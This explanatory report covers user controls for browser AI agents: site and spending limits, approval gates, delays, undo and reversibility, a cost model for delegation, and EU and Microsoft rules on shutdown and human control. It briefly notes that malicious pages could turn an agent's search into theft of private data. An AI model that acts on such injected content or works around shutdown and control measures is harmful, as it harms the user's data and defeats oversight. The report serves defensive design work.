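Some products and prototypes let users limit which websites an agent uses. ChatGPT's extension asks before it uses a new site, and Magentic-UI lets users list permitted sites in advance, so the traveller could confine the agent to one airline and two hotel chains. A spending limit is harder to enforce inside the agent. If the traveller only writes "at most €500" in the request, the limit holds only if the model keeps track of it and follows it. A prepaid card with €500 on it caps spending whatever the model does, but the agent could still spend €490 on the wrong hotel.

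A limit can also tighten during a run. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval before an agent sends anything out once it has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs and found that the rule would have stopped the agent to ask for approval in all 29 successful attacks they could analyse, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule averaged about 1.6 approval requests per run and made only nine more requests in total than the simpler one. No real users answered these requests, so the test doesn't show how many attacks people would have approved.

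A delay holds an irreversible action for a while so that the user can cancel it. The traveller might get a message that the agent will book the hotel in ten minutes. Unlike a gate, a delay lets the run finish if the traveller is busy and has no objection. CowPilot's five seconds are a very short delay, and Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds. Delays are less suitable for booking the last cheap seat on a flight, which could sell in the meantime, and they protect only people who see the message in time.

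### What undo can restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which the software can always roll back, from changes to the outside world, which it can reverse only partly. For example, the software could delete the agent's history from the point where it chose the flight and let it choose again. *AgentRewind* (2026) adds a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. But if the agent has already bought the ticket, rolling back its history only makes it forget the purchase. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and that undoing external effects such as payments is even rarer.

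According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements. The software must have a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A flight booking fails the second requirement if the airline has to agree to a refund. An email to the hotel fails the third, even if the traveller can delete it.

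Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, 115 fell into the least reversible class. The researchers made these draft ratings with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI help, 75 stayed the same and 67 became stricter, so users may be able to undo actions even less often than the draft suggests.

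Sometimes an agent can compensate for an action it can't reverse, for example by cancelling a hotel booking for a fee. TaskVM labels actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and before a rollback it shows which effects will remain. Undoing an action can also cause new damage. If a friend has added a train to a shared itinerary since the agent changed it, restoring the old version deletes the train.

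### Whether control defeats the purpose of delegating

One Magentic-UI participant objected that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Whether the objection also applies to other kinds of control depends on how much attention they take and how expensive mistakes are. Roughly, delegating is worthwhile if

$$A + pR < M$$

Here $A$ is the time the user spends on the run, $p$ is the chance that a mistake gets through, $R$ is the time or money needed to repair the mistake, expressed in minutes, and $M$ is the time the task takes by hand. Suppose booking the trip by hand takes 15 minutes. The other numbers below are also assumptions, and the last two columns show $A + pR$.

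| Control | Attention | Chance of a mistake | Refundable booking (repair costs 20 minutes) | Non-refundable booking (repair costs 120 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the plan and approve the payment | 6 minutes | 10% | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Watch the whole run | 12 minutes | 3% | 12.6 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

For a refundable booking, two short interventions save the traveller seven minutes, while watching the agent saves hardly any time. For a non-refundable one, neither is better than booking by hand. Under these assumptions, choosing a refundable fare helps the traveller more than watching the agent. The calculation ignores the mistakes people make when booking for themselves, so it somewhat understates the value of delegating.

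Better status signals can reduce how much attention users need to give a running agent. *Sidekick* (2026) uses ambient cues to show what an agent is doing in the background, then summarises its actions when the user returns. In a study with 30 participants, people multitasked better with it than with text updates.

The objection also assumes that users want to hand over the whole task. WebSeek, a browser extension presented in *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026), lets the user and an AI work on the same tables. The 15 people who used it to research products and check news stories found the ability to edit the data directly indispensable. For the trip, the AI could fill in a table of hotels, and the traveller could delete the noisy ones and choose from the rest. This takes more time than delegating the whole task, but many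 people would rather choose their own hotel.

### Which tasks justify full autonomy

| Design | When the user acts | What the user has to do | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot | Before any action | Watch throughout | Research prototype |
| Magentic-UI | Before the run, at guarded actions, or any time | Review the plan and answer requests | Research prototype |
| LEASH | After the run | Check the results | In use at one journal |
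| TaskVM | At any time | Edit the intended outcome | Research prototype |
| Draft | Before submission | Read and submit it | Claude in Chrome, for purchases |
| Site limits | Before the run or at a new site | Choose the sites | ChatGPT's extension, Magentic-UI |
| Spending limit | Before the run | Set an amount | Outside the agent, with a prepaid card |
| Delay | Shortly before the action takes effect | Object in time | CowPilot; Gmail for email |
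| Undo | Afterwards | Notice the mistake | TaskVM, for some actions |

A sensible combination of these designs for the Lisbon trip would be a short plan review, a list of permitted sites and a draft that stops at the payment page. The traveller would still need a text box for corrections, because none of the three helps if a meeting moves to another day during the run.

Finding and comparing flights suits full autonomy much better than booking them does. A bad search result does little harm, and the traveller can check it before buying anything. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend their approver level, L4, for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. Most of the Magentic-UI participants also expected to use such agents mainly for gathering information.

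If the agent is signed in to the traveller's accounts, a malicious page could turn even a low-stakes search into a theft of private data. Full autonomy therefore makes most sense when the agent has little access, takes no irreversible actions and produces something the user can easily check. It may also suit routine tasks with precise rules, though even the journal that uses LEASH leaves rejections to a person.

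### What laws and company rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a booking agent, a safe halt could require more than stopping immediately, since stopping between the two bookings leaves the traveller with a flight but no hotel.

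But Article 14 would not normally apply to a booking agent. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so a browser agent that filters applications for an employer could fall under it. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

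Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page code will guide model development from 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links it to growing industry concern about keeping future AI under human control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

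Such rules work only if the model follows them, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should not depend on the model's cooperation and that controls over its access and actions "must sit outside the model". Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella's seven rules for companies include an emergency brake that lets an authorized person stop a model mid-task. That person might be an administrator and not the employee who asked for the trip.

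A user who can only stop an agent has less control than one who can steer it. For example, a traveller who stops an agent before it books the wrong hotel has to find another one without its help. Article 14's power to "intervene" could include steering, but the text lists a stop button as an alternative.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest autonomy level at which each may operate. The traveller's employer could then expect an agent certified for L2 to let users take over, and one certified for L3 to at least accept changes to its work. Developers would have to renew the certificate whenever a change to the model, tools or environment could alter the agent's behaviour. Companies update browser agents every few weeks, so the certifying body would need a fast procedure for minor changes, which Feng and colleagues also suggest.
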